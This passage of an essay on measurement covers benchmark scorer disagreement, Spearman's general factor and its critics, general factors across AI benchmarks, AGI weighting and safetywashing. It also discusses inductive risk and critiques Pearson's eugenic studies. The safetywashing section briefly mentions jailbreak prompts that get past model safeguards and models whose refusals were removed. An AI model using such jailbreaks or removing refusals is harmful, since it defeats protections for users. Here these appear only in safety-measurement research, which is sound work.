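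In the last three rows, however, a model that looks good on a category such as privacy on one benchmark may well look bad on another. Among the prompts that divided the scorers most, the researchers found questions such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One scorer penalised any substantial explanation, while another labelled a reply unsafe only if it gave step-by-step instructions. Some also marked down replies that refused a request and then explained the issue, while others treated them as safe. The scorers disagree, as people do, about what a model ought to say on a sensitive subject, and an average over the five benchmarks would hide this. The prompts may also have differed, because the researchers matched categories by their labels, and two benchmarks can use "privacy" for different things.

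Thirteen models is a small sample, and the four standard ones have only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The exact rates probably don't carry over to those systems. Scorers might disagree less about a model that flatly refuses most harmful requests, or more about one that tends to give long, partly helpful answers. The experiment also compared whole scorers, so except among the three that share a judge, it can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the instructions, the scale or the cut-off. No panel of people marked the replies, so these results don't show whether 12%, 29% or 45% was closest to the share a careful reader would have called unsafe.

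## Reducing many scores to one number

A school that marks its pupils in six subjects can rank them in six ways, and an AI developer with ten benchmark results for each model can rank its models in ten. Parents, buyers and governments usually want a single ranking. The simplest method is to average the scores, but somebody has to decide how much each subject or benchmark counts. In 1904 Charles Spearman thought he had found a way to avoid that decision, because the correlations between subjects seemed to reveal a single ability behind all of them.

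### Spearman's general factor

Spearman tested 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school or a preparatory school. He measured how well they could tell apart similar pitches, shades and weights, and compared the results with several estimates of their intelligence, some of which came from exams or teachers. To estimate the village children's common sense, he asked the oldest child to rank her companions by their sharpness out of school, then asked the second oldest to do the same. The rector's wife also tried, but declined to judge children she hardly knew.

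His best data came from the preparatory school, where he concentrated on 22 boys who took music lessons. He observed these correlations:

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

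Every correlation is positive, so boys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. The correlations also fall fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy. He explained it by supposing that every subject draws on something common to all of them, in different amounts, and also on an ability specific to that subject. He described the common part as "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and left open what it was.

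Spearman was less cautious about its size. Errors of measurement make correlations look smaller than they are, so he divided each observed correlation by a measure of how well repeated measurements agreed. For the village children, intelligence correlated with sensory discrimination at only 0.38. The estimates of intelligence correlated with each other at 0.55 and those of discrimination at 0.25, so the corrected figure was 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or slightly more than the maximum of 1. He averaged this result with some lower ones, got almost exactly 1, and concluded that general intelligence and general discrimination were the same thing. This was far too confident for a sample of 24 children, since the formula would have given 0.87 if the 0.25 had been 0.35.

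The school subjects Spearman used also affected what he found. After correction, classics correlated with general intelligence at 0.99, English at 0.90 and mathematics at 0.86. Spearman was surprised to see classics so far ahead of English. But boys at English preparatory schools spent much of their week on Latin and Greek, so the order may partly reflect what the school cared about. He also adjusted the boys' class rank for their age and took the result to represent "Native Capacity", but this adjustment does not remove the effects of teaching or of a bookish home.

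### The tetrad condition

Spearman later turned the hierarchy into an exact criterion. Suppose four tests have only one general factor in common and correlate with it at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These correlations are called the tests' loadings. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
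| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations for the two pairs gives the same answer each time:

- *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

All three products contain the same four loadings, so they must be equal. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), which defends Spearman, sets out the tetrad condition: the difference between any two of these products is zero. For example, *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄*r*₂₃ = 0. A researcher who has only the correlations can then calculate the loadings. For test 1, the square of the loading is *r*₁₂*r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9.

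Some sets of positive correlations fail. Suppose tests 1 and 2 are about words and tests 3 and 4 are about numbers. If each of these pairs correlates at 0.7 and all the other correlations are 0.2, the products are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.04, which one factor cannot explain. In Spearman's data, the products for classics, English, mathematics and music are much closer to equal, at 0.40, 0.36 and 0.40. With so few boys, the difference could easily be due to chance.

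### Thomson's dice

Spearman took a good hierarchy as proof of a general factor. Godfrey Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that this was a mistake. He used dice to avoid any argument about psychology.

Six dice and four tests are enough for a small version of his argument. Each die counts towards a different pair of tests, so one counts towards tests 1 and 2, another towards tests 1 and 3, and so on. Each test score is the total of three dice, and any two tests share exactly one die. Every correlation is therefore 1/3, the product of any two correlations is 1/9, and the tetrad condition holds perfectly. Spearman's method would find a general factor with a loading of 0.58 on each test, even though no die affects more than two of the four tests.

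Thomson built a larger and more realistic example, with ten tests and 145 dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's criterion, on which a score of 1 indicated a general factor, and the dice averaged 1.04. Thomson calculated that he would need more than a thousand subjects to begin telling his correlations apart from those of a true general factor.

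Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping narrower abilities. He wrote that nobody should infer from his dice that general ability was a fiction. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. This was true but irrelevant, because Thomson only needed an example that passed the test without a general factor.

He later proposed that the mind contains many small "bonds", such as inherited traits, facts and habits, and that each test uses a random sample of them. This theory can reproduce the table of invented correlations above. Suppose there are 100 bonds, and the four tests use 81, 64, 49 and 36 of them. Tests 1 and 2 will share about 52, so their correlation will be about 52 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72, and the other correlations will also match the table. All four tests will share only about nine bonds.

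Tredoux replies that bonds which can help with any test are just general intelligence divided into small parts. This is partly right, since in the example a person's total across all 100 bonds would correlate with the tests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, exactly as Spearman's factor does. But the two theories differ about causes. If Spearman was right, there might be one thing in the brain to discover and perhaps to improve, whereas if Thomson was right, someone who improves a few bonds will do better on some tests but not on others.

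### Thurstone's separate abilities

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought it more useful to look for several abilities than for one. *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934) presented new methods for what he called the problem of isolating the different mental abilities. In a study published in 1938, he gave 56 tests to 240 students and found about seven "primary" abilities, including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers and spatial visualisation.

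Thurstone could disagree with Spearman about the same data because more than one set of factors can fit the same correlations. Suppose two word tests correlate at 0.58, two number tests correlate at 0.58, and each word test correlates with each number test at 0.40. Here are two sets of loadings that both fit.

| | General | Words versus numbers | Verbal | Numerical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
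| Each word test | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Each number test | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products recovers the correlation between the tests. The first pair of columns, which includes a general factor, gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 for similar tests and 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 for different ones. The second pair, which includes only a verbal and a numerical ability, gives the same correlations, apart from rounding.

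Thurstone preferred descriptions in which each test depends on as few abilities as possible. In this example, the word tests can be purely verbal and the number tests purely numerical only if the two abilities correlate at 0.40 / 0.58, or about 0.69. That correlation then needs an explanation, and a general factor can return at a higher level. Thurstone eventually accepted this. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), researchers now widely agree on a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specific abilities below it.

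### Is g a real thing?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a real thing that causes the scores it summarises. Gould argued that *g* depends on the mathematical description a researcher prefers, and that it disappears in Thurstone's equally valid description. Spearman gave some grounds for the charge in *The Abilities of Man* (1927), where he discussed *g* in terms of "mental energy", although all his evidence for such an energy came from correlations.

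Psychologists who use *g* reply that it is too consistent and too useful to be an accident of method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists their main evidence. Test scores correlate positively in almost every population that researchers have studied, and the main factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. The general factors from several independently assembled sets of tests correlated above 0.95 with one another. *g* also predicts education, job performance and health.

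This is a good answer to the claim that *g* is arbitrary. Gould was wrong to suggest that Thurstone's method gets rid of it, because the positive correlations remain however we describe them. But neither replication nor prediction shows that *g* has a single cause. A consumer price index also replicates, since two statisticians who fill large baskets with different goods will get similar rates of inflation, and it helps to predict wage demands. Yet the index only summarizes price rises and does not cause them. Thomson's theory also predicts similar results from different sets of tests, provided each set draws on enough bonds.

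Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a capacity in the mind that produces the pattern. There is very strong evidence for psychometric *g*, but psychological *g* remains a respectable hypothesis that the correlations alone can't confirm or rule out.

### From a general factor to a single ranking

Much of this dispute was technical, and people of any political view could have settled it. Passing Spearman's test does not prove there is a general factor, as anyone can check with six dice. More than one set of factors can fit the same correlations, as the table of loadings shows. Whether *g* has one cause in the brain is an empirical question.

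How to use *g* is a separate question. In 1904 Spearman hoped that his method would provide a "general rational basis for public examinations". He proposed to find out how accurately each exam measured general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence mattered for each post compared with honesty, zeal, physical fitness and other qualities. This is sensible, and it implies that the best ranking of candidates depends on the job. Eight years later, he and Hart were considering a minimum score for the right to have children. Correlations alone could not support that proposal, because it also depends on the beliefs that general intelligence matters more in a parent than qualities such as kindness or patience, and that the state should enforce this ranking.

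In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman sorted theories of ability into "monarchic", "oligarchic" and "anarchic" ones, which suggests that he saw a likeness between minds and governments. But belief in social hierarchy does not seem enough to explain why people believed in *g*. Thomson, the best-known critic of *g*, devised tests for selecting schoolchildren, and *Intelligence, Education and Society*, a study of his lectures, notes that he also spoke about the "differential birth rate", the worry that less intelligent families were having more children. He could reject Spearman's proof and still want to rank children by intelligence, because adding up marks does not require any theory of what causes them.

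The idea of *g* gave people a reason to think that the ranking already existed in nature, so nobody had to choose how much each ability should count. A technical argument like Thomson's can remove that reason, but it doesn't determine which weights an examiner should use instead.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers have since repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models instead of schoolboys and benchmarks instead of school subjects. A common method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most across the models. With five benchmarks, this total, called the first component, would account for about 20% of the variance if the scores were uncorrelated, or somewhat more in a small sample, and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

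David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a large analysis of this kind in 2024, covering 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because they found plenty of acquired knowledge but little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

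| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance due to the main factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All three percentages are higher than the 40 to 60% usually found for people. They measure how closely scores rise and fall together across a group of models, not how capable any model is. A factor could account for 90% of the variance in a group of very weak models, as long as the models that scored higher on one test also scored higher on the others.

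The result also depends on the choice of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology for AI models, including Raven's matrices, in which the task is to find the missing piece of a pattern. The models' average scores on the adapted tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The study included only ten models, so neither correlation is precise, but a set of benchmarks with more such puzzles might well have had a weaker general factor.

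Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened since early 2024. To compare periods, he used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Variance due to the main factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

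He suggests that the developers at first all took the same approach, building larger models, then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, programming or the use of tools. The last row is almost no evidence for this, though it may be true. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks, the main factor still accounted for 64% or more about one time in twenty. Chance produces even higher percentages with four models, and he accepts that four are too few to test.

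The fall from 92% to 80% has slightly more evidence behind it, but it has another possible explanation. By mid-2024, many models were close to full marks on the older benchmarks. When all the models score between 90 and 95, chance affects their ranking more and the correlations shrink. Spearman used a similar argument in 1904 to explain why other researchers had found low correlations among students at Columbia University, who were all fairly able.

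### Why models are not like a sample of people

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size, spelling and running speed will all correlate, because older children have bigger feet, spell better and run faster. A careless psychologist could extract a general factor from the three. Spearman knew about this danger. In one group of village children, the correlation between intelligence and the ability to tell pitches apart was −0.25, but it became +0.41 after he allowed for age and measurement error.

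A model's release date has a similar effect to a child's age. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models do better than earlier ones at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains part of the 90%, but among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on the others.

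Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores largely reflect the number of parameters in a model. People have no comparable difference in size, since one child doesn't have a hundred times as many neurons as another. When Kearns treated size as a separate cause that affects several capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared. The resulting statistical model also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on principal components.

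AI developers know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and tune their models to do well on them. People who take an IQ test have usually not spent the previous year practising it. If a developer works on mathematics, programming and science questions at once, the three scores will rise together even if the improvements have nothing in common. Models also learn from much of the same internet text. Public leaderboards often include many retrained versions of one original model, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

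The factor is still useful for prediction. If a new model does well on nine benchmarks, a buyer can reasonably expect it to do well on a tenth, whether the reason is its size, its date or some shared mechanism. But the prediction relies on developers continuing to build models in much the same way. It could fail for a model trained heavily for one purpose, which may be the kind the buyer is considering.

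### The weights in a definition of AGI

Some researchers have used theories of human intelligence to decide what a capability metric should measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used version of the hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom.

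The definition has ten components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

The abilities came from the theory, but the authors chose to weight them equally. They wanted to reward breadth, which is reasonable for a definition of *general* intelligence. But with equal weights, how much an ability counts depends on how the list is divided. Memory makes up three of the ten components and so counts for 30% of the total, while reasoning is one component and counts for 10%. If the authors had treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, each of the nine components would have counted for about 11%, and memory for 22%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term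 memories, so leaving that component out would have raised its total from 57% to 63%.

Different weights can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model A is excellent at academic work and poor at everything else, while model B performs more evenly across tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning (each) | 90 | 60 |
| The other six abilities (each) | 20 | 50 |
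| Total with equal weights (40% and 60%) | 48 | 54 |
| Total with 60% for the first four, 40% for the rest | 62 | 56 |

With equal weights, B wins by six points. If the four academic abilities count for 60% of the total, A wins by six. A comes first only if those four get more than half the weight. A law firm and a company that builds household robots would have good reasons to choose different weights.

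Any average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. An AI with full marks on nine components and zero for storing long-term memories would score 90%, although it could not learn a colleague's name. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rightly recommend looking at the separate scores as well as the total, but a headline has room only for the total.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance across an environment of tasks. This avoids reification because it doesn't assume any hidden property behind the scores. They also recommend looking at how success falls as tasks get harder, because two models with the same average can fail at very different levels of difficulty. But expected performance is an average weighted by the probability of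 each task, and somebody has to choose those probabilities. For example, they might assign 30% to writing emails and 1% to diagnosing diseases.

Spearman hoped the weights could come from the data, and the first principal component does provide a set. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, they were almost equal. When he added a sixth benchmark, which left only nine models with complete results, the weight of the programming test dropped to less than half that of the knowledge tests, though programming was no less important than before. The method gives the most weight to tests whose results agree with the others, so a test of something valuable but unusual will get little weight. For example, if honesty were unrelated to a model's other scores, it would get almost none.

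### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from general capability. They extracted a main factor from ordinary capability benchmarks, used it to give each model a capability score, and correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including one of about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as if they were progress in safety.

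The pattern had exceptions. Scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, did not follow capability closely. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models generally scored worse on safety because they knew more.

The choice of formula mattered here, as it had for Pearson and Yule. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. If model A is always 50% confident and right half the time, and model B is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and have a calibration error of zero. But their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between confidence and outcome, are 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B, where lower is better. B scores better only because it is right more often.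 Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability very closely, while calibration error did not.

A safety benchmark may still be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Marks in French and mathematics correlated at 0.67 in Spearman's school, but a boy could still pass one and fail the other. Greater capability can also make a model safer in some respects. For example, a model that knows more medicine will give fewer parents the wrong dose. The correlation is a stronger objection when a developer claims that a new model is safer because its TruthfulQA score rose. If the model is also larger and better at everything else, readers can't tell whether the developer's safety work made any difference.

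Spearman's method of allowing for age could help with this. Suppose that two safety benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7, and each correlates with capability at 0.8. With capability held constant, Spearman's formula gives the correlation between the two benchmarks as

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.17

Almost all of the apparent agreement about safety would then come from capability.

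Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 2026 experiment with 13 models provides an indirect check. Two of the models whose refusals people had removed always ranked among the four least safe. Removing refusals usually leaves most of a model's other abilities intact, so capability is unlikely to explain the low ranks. The experiment did not include capability scores, so it could not test this directly, but it fits the 2024 result for jailbreaks. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests seem to measure something developers can change separately from capability, while tests of whether it answers correctly may mostly measure how much it knows.

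## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A model that refuses 300 harmful requests out of 300 might still answer the next one. Deciding that 300 refusals are enough risks accepting a false claim of safety, while asking for more risks holding back a safe and useful model. Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Pearson faced it whenever he published on drink, poverty or immigration.

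### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

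Suppose a factory must either release a batch of medicine or destroy it. Releasing a contaminated batch would cause a loss *L*, and destroying a sound one would cause a smaller loss *W*. If the batch is sound with probability *p*, the expected loss from releasing it is (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected loss from destroying it is *pW*. Releasing it is better when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *W*)

If contamination is 99 times as bad as waste, the factory needs to be more than 99% sure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, being more than 50% sure is enough.

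Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should only report *p* and let other people supply *L* and *W*. The same vaccine might go to children or to animals, so a scientist has no single measure of how bad an error would be. His reply is strong when many people use one result for different purposes, and it stops scientists from hiding their own priorities in a verdict.

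It is weaker when scientists have to make choices before they can calculate *p*. Heather Douglas made this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using the dioxin experiments on rats. Besides classifying tissue samples, toxicologists had to estimate the risk from doses much lower than those they had given the rats. They could assume that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, or that risk falls in a straight line to zero, so that even a low dose carries some. The results at high doses could not show which assumption was right. Toxicologists can publish both estimates, and probably should, but they can't publish alternative estimates for every doubtful tissue sample and every excluded rat.

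### Elderton and Pearson on parents who drink

Temperance campaigners had long claimed that drinkers had sickly and backward children. Ethel Elderton, a researcher in the Eugenics Laboratory, tested this with Pearson's help in 1910. *The Times* summarised their study, and a New Zealand newspaper repeated the summary (online at Papers Past as *National Eugenics*). The study covered 3,604 children, 1,062 of them from an ordinary elementary school in Edinburgh. The other 2,542 were in records from Manchester's special schools, and every Manchester family included a child whom the authorities classed as mentally defective.

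| Comparison | What Elderton and Pearson reported |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths | More among drinkers' children |
| Height and weight | Slightly greater among sober parents' children, after allowing for age |
| General health | Slightly better among drinkers' children, with less tuberculosis and epilepsy |
| Intelligence | Any relationship too slight to tell its direction |

Elderton and Pearson reported "no marked relation" between parents' drinking and children's intelligence, physique or disease. They also stated flatly that parental alcoholism was not the source of mental defect. The Manchester data could not support that claim, because investigators had chosen the families for having a defective child. To learn whether parents' drinking causes mental defect, one has to compare how often mental defect occurs in the children of drinking and sober parents.

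Another difficulty is that Elderton and Pearson could measure only the children who survived. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1911) An Attempt to Correct Some of the Misstatements* gives child death rates of 33 to 36% for drinking parents and 25 to 28% for sober ones. If drink did most harm to the weakest babies, many of them died before anyone could weigh them at school, and the survivors would look healthier than drinkers' children as a whole.

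John Maynard Keynes, then a young economist at Cambridge, attacked the study in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, and his senior colleague Alfred Marshall wrote to *The Times*. Pearson quoted and answered both in a pamphlet, *Supplement to the Memoir Entitled* (Pearson, 1910). Keynes mainly objected that the Edinburgh district was so poor that the study compared "drunken stock with bad subnormal stock". More than half of the families received charity, and 74% lived in one or two rooms. Marshall suggested that the drinkers were strong men brought down by drink, while the sober men were there because they could not earn a living anywhere better.

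Suppose strong sober men earn 40 shillings a week and move away, while strong drinkers and weak sober men both earn 25 shillings and stay. If strong fathers have stronger children, drink could do real harm and, among the families who stayed, the drinkers' children might still look the same as the sober men's.

Pearson answered that drinkers and sober men earned almost identical wages, about 25 shillings, and followed the same trades. The share of men who drank was 54% in the worst-paid trades, 51% in the middle group and 59% in the best-paid. This is good evidence against Marshall's view that drinkers collected in low-grade jobs. But equal wages do not show that the men were equally able to begin with. If drinking lowers a man's earnings, a drinker who earns as much as his sober neighbour was probably the abler of the two. Pearson mocked this idea by saying that the sober men might also have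 earned 40 shillings if they had drunk no tea. Yet he and Elderton had themselves attributed a slight difference in wages to employers' dislike of drinkers.

Keynes's other arguments varied in quality. He noted that the study seldom recorded whether parents drank when their children were born, up to 12 years earlier. Pearson replied that some of the children must have been born after the drinking began, so the drinkers' children should still have looked worse as a group if drink did harm. That is true, but the difference would have been smaller, so finding only a small difference is weaker evidence that drink is harmless. Keynes's emphasis on how little the school's 14-year-olds weighed was less convincing, because, as Pearson pointed out, there were only five boys and two girls of that age. Pearson also showed that 79% of 50,000 children in Glasgow's poorer districts lived in one or two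 rooms, so the Edinburgh families were not unusually badly housed for a Scottish city.

The argument was partly about who had to prove what. Pearson insisted that his critics could succeed only with evidence that the drinking and sober parents were originally different kinds of people. But his own conclusion depended on their being similar, and he admitted that nobody could be certain of this without measuring the parents. Keynes wrote privately of Pearson to the biologist William Bateson that "the man is a liar", according to the University of Southampton's *Karl Pearson*.

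Elderton and Pearson could fairly have concluded that the surviving schoolchildren of drinkers in these samples looked much like the rest. In a notice of the study, The Spectator (1910) quoted its finding that a father's drinking had no noticeable influence on a child's health, while a mother's had a small one. Elderton and Pearson thought the home was the likely reason for the mother's influence. Doctors now know that heavy drinking in pregnancy can permanently damage a child's brain and growth.

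### Why Pearson's two sets of correlations were not comparable

The drinking study supported Pearson's wider case that heredity matters far more than environment. In his 1910 lecture, the sibling correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.65 and the environmental correlations from 0.00 to 0.11. His laboratory kept adding to both lists. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Elderton (1909) The Relative Strength of Nurture and Nature* reports that in a later edition the averages were about 0.51 for heredity and 0.03 for environment.

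Pearson compared everything that siblings share with single features of a home, and he also used different traits on each side of the comparison. Height, eye colour and head shape were on the hereditary list, while weight and eyesight were on the environmental one. Better housing won't change a child's eye colour, so a high sibling correlation for eye colour isn't evidence about how better housing would affect a child's weight.

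Crude measurement could also have made the environmental figures smaller. Suppose the overall quality of a home correlates with a child's weight at 0.5, and the father's wage, a rough guide to that quality, correlates with it at 0.3. If the wage affects weight only through the home, the two will correlate at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the researchers then study a poor district where wages vary only half as much as in the whole population, the figure drops to about 0.08. This is within Pearson's range, even though the home matters a great deal in this example. Magnello also mentions a few extreme cases or unrepresentative samples as possible reasons for the low figures.

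Some critics proposed adding the environmental correlations together, and Pearson was right to reject this. If five features of a home are unrelated to one another and each correlates with weight at 0.1, their joint correlation is √(5 × 0.1²) = 0.22, not 0.5. But his two lists still weren't comparable, because he would have needed something like a comparison between siblings raised apart and unrelated children raised together.

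### Pearson and Moul on Jewish immigrant children

In 1925 Pearson and his colleague Margaret Moul began publishing a study of Jewish children whose families had come from Russia and Poland. The laboratory had examined the children at the Jews' Free School in East London before the First World War. Pearson and Moul considered whether Britain should restrict immigration, and whether it should do so by race. They concluded that these immigrants were on average "somewhat inferior physically and mentally to the native population".

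*Karl Pearson and Eugenics*, by the statisticians Delzell and Poliak (2012), examines the first two parts of the study. Pearson and Moul took all the children from one school and called them a fair random sample. They examined no non-Jewish children and used other people's figures instead, some of them collected five to ten years apart. The sample seems to have included many siblings, who do not provide independent evidence. The headmaster, who had given permission for the study, later said he had no idea that it concerned immigration.

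Teachers rated the children's intelligence on Pearson's scale, which he said measured innate ability. Pearson and Moul compared the ratings with whether the parents could read and write. They first kept all the grades separate and found no significant relationship, so they reduced the grades to two.

| Parents | Boys rated "intelligent" or better | Girls rated "intelligent" or better |
| --- | --- | --- |
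| Both literate | 164 of 286 (57%) | 94 of 263 (36%) |
| One or both illiterate | 155 of 321 (48%) | 90 of 296 (30%) |

Delzell and Poliak reanalysed the two-grade tables with the chi-square test. The test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if parents' literacy and children's ratings were unrelated. They got 0.03 for boys and 0.21 for girls. They could also reproduce Pearson and Moul's correlation for boys but not for girls, so they suspect that Pearson and Moul miscalculated the girls' figure.

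Pearson and Moul said that the boys' result "confirms" the girls'. Delzell and Poliak object that one group's significant result cannot confirm another's, and that there was no evidence at all of a relationship among girls. Their objection goes too far, because the gap runs in the same direction in both groups and combining the two *p*-values by a standard method gives about 0.02. The more serious problem is that Pearson and Moul merged the grades after the first analysis had failed. Researchers who try several ways of grouping their data will find a "significant" result by luck more often than the *p*-value suggests.

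Pearson and Moul decided that the relationship was too slight for a literacy test to improve the next generation much. They then asked whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen. A strong relationship would have been a reason to exclude illiterate parents, but when they found a weak one, they offered a different reason to exclude them.

Pearson and Moul treated tuberculosis in the same way. The Jewish children's neck glands were healthier than those of non-Jewish children, which suggested some resistance to the disease. The physician William Feldman had also published London death rates of 13.3 per 10,000 for Jews and 17.9 for others. Pearson and Moul questioned whether he had allowed for age, and objected that his figures came only from Whitechapel. They preferred rates of 20.5 and 30.6 for Jews in two Polish towns around 1900, but gave no rates for the towns' other inhabitants.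 They added that even if fewer Jews died of the disease, a population with many chronic cases might be "less efficient".

Their best evidence on tuberculosis was that 1.62% of the Jewish boys had active disease, compared with 0.60 to 0.74% of boys in ordinary London schools. Delzell and Poliak argue that if the London figures counted only active cases, the Jewish rate would be lower, but on these numbers it would still be more than twice the London rate. They are right that nobody knows how the London doctors defined a case. The 1.62% also represents only about ten boys, and a special examination may find cases that a routine school inspection misses.

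The children's clothes provide a third example. Even after trying to allow for income, Pearson and Moul found that the Jewish children were worse dressed than others, and they took this as a sign of a lower standard of life. *Statistical Prejudice*, a draft book chapter, points out that the parents may have been saving the money or spending it on education, a sort of patience that eugenicists usually praised.

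### Did welcome and unwelcome results meet the same standard?

Pearson knew the right objections, because he made them to other people.

| Objection | To whom Pearson made it | What Pearson and Moul did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comparison group | Keynes, on drinking among parents of "feeble-minded" children | Used Polish death rates for Jews alone |
| Only one locality | Feldman, on Whitechapel | Used one school |
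| Too few cases | Keynes, on seven 14-year-olds | Seldom gave the size of comparison groups |

Delzell and Poliak, drawing on the historian Stephen Stigler, add that Pearson worked hard to find representative data for the drinking study. They think he was less careful in the study of immigrants because he wanted a particular answer. The contrast is real but may be smaller than they suggest, since the drinking study also had serious gaps and its result also suited a believer in heredity. The result did not suit all eugenicists, however, and the chairman of the Eugenics Education Society publicly attacked it.

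Rudner's argument allows different standards of evidence for different conclusions when one error would do more harm than the other. But it doesn't support Pearson's standard, because wrongly judging the immigrants inferior could help to keep out people fleeing persecution, so this conclusion needed stronger evidence than its opposite. Pearson and Moul recognised this harm, writing that most of those excluded might face hardship and "possibly the tortures" they had met in Eastern Europe, but did not ask for better evidence. Pearson also maintained that his laboratory had no axe to grind, so he could not openly defend his standard as a choice about which error to risk.

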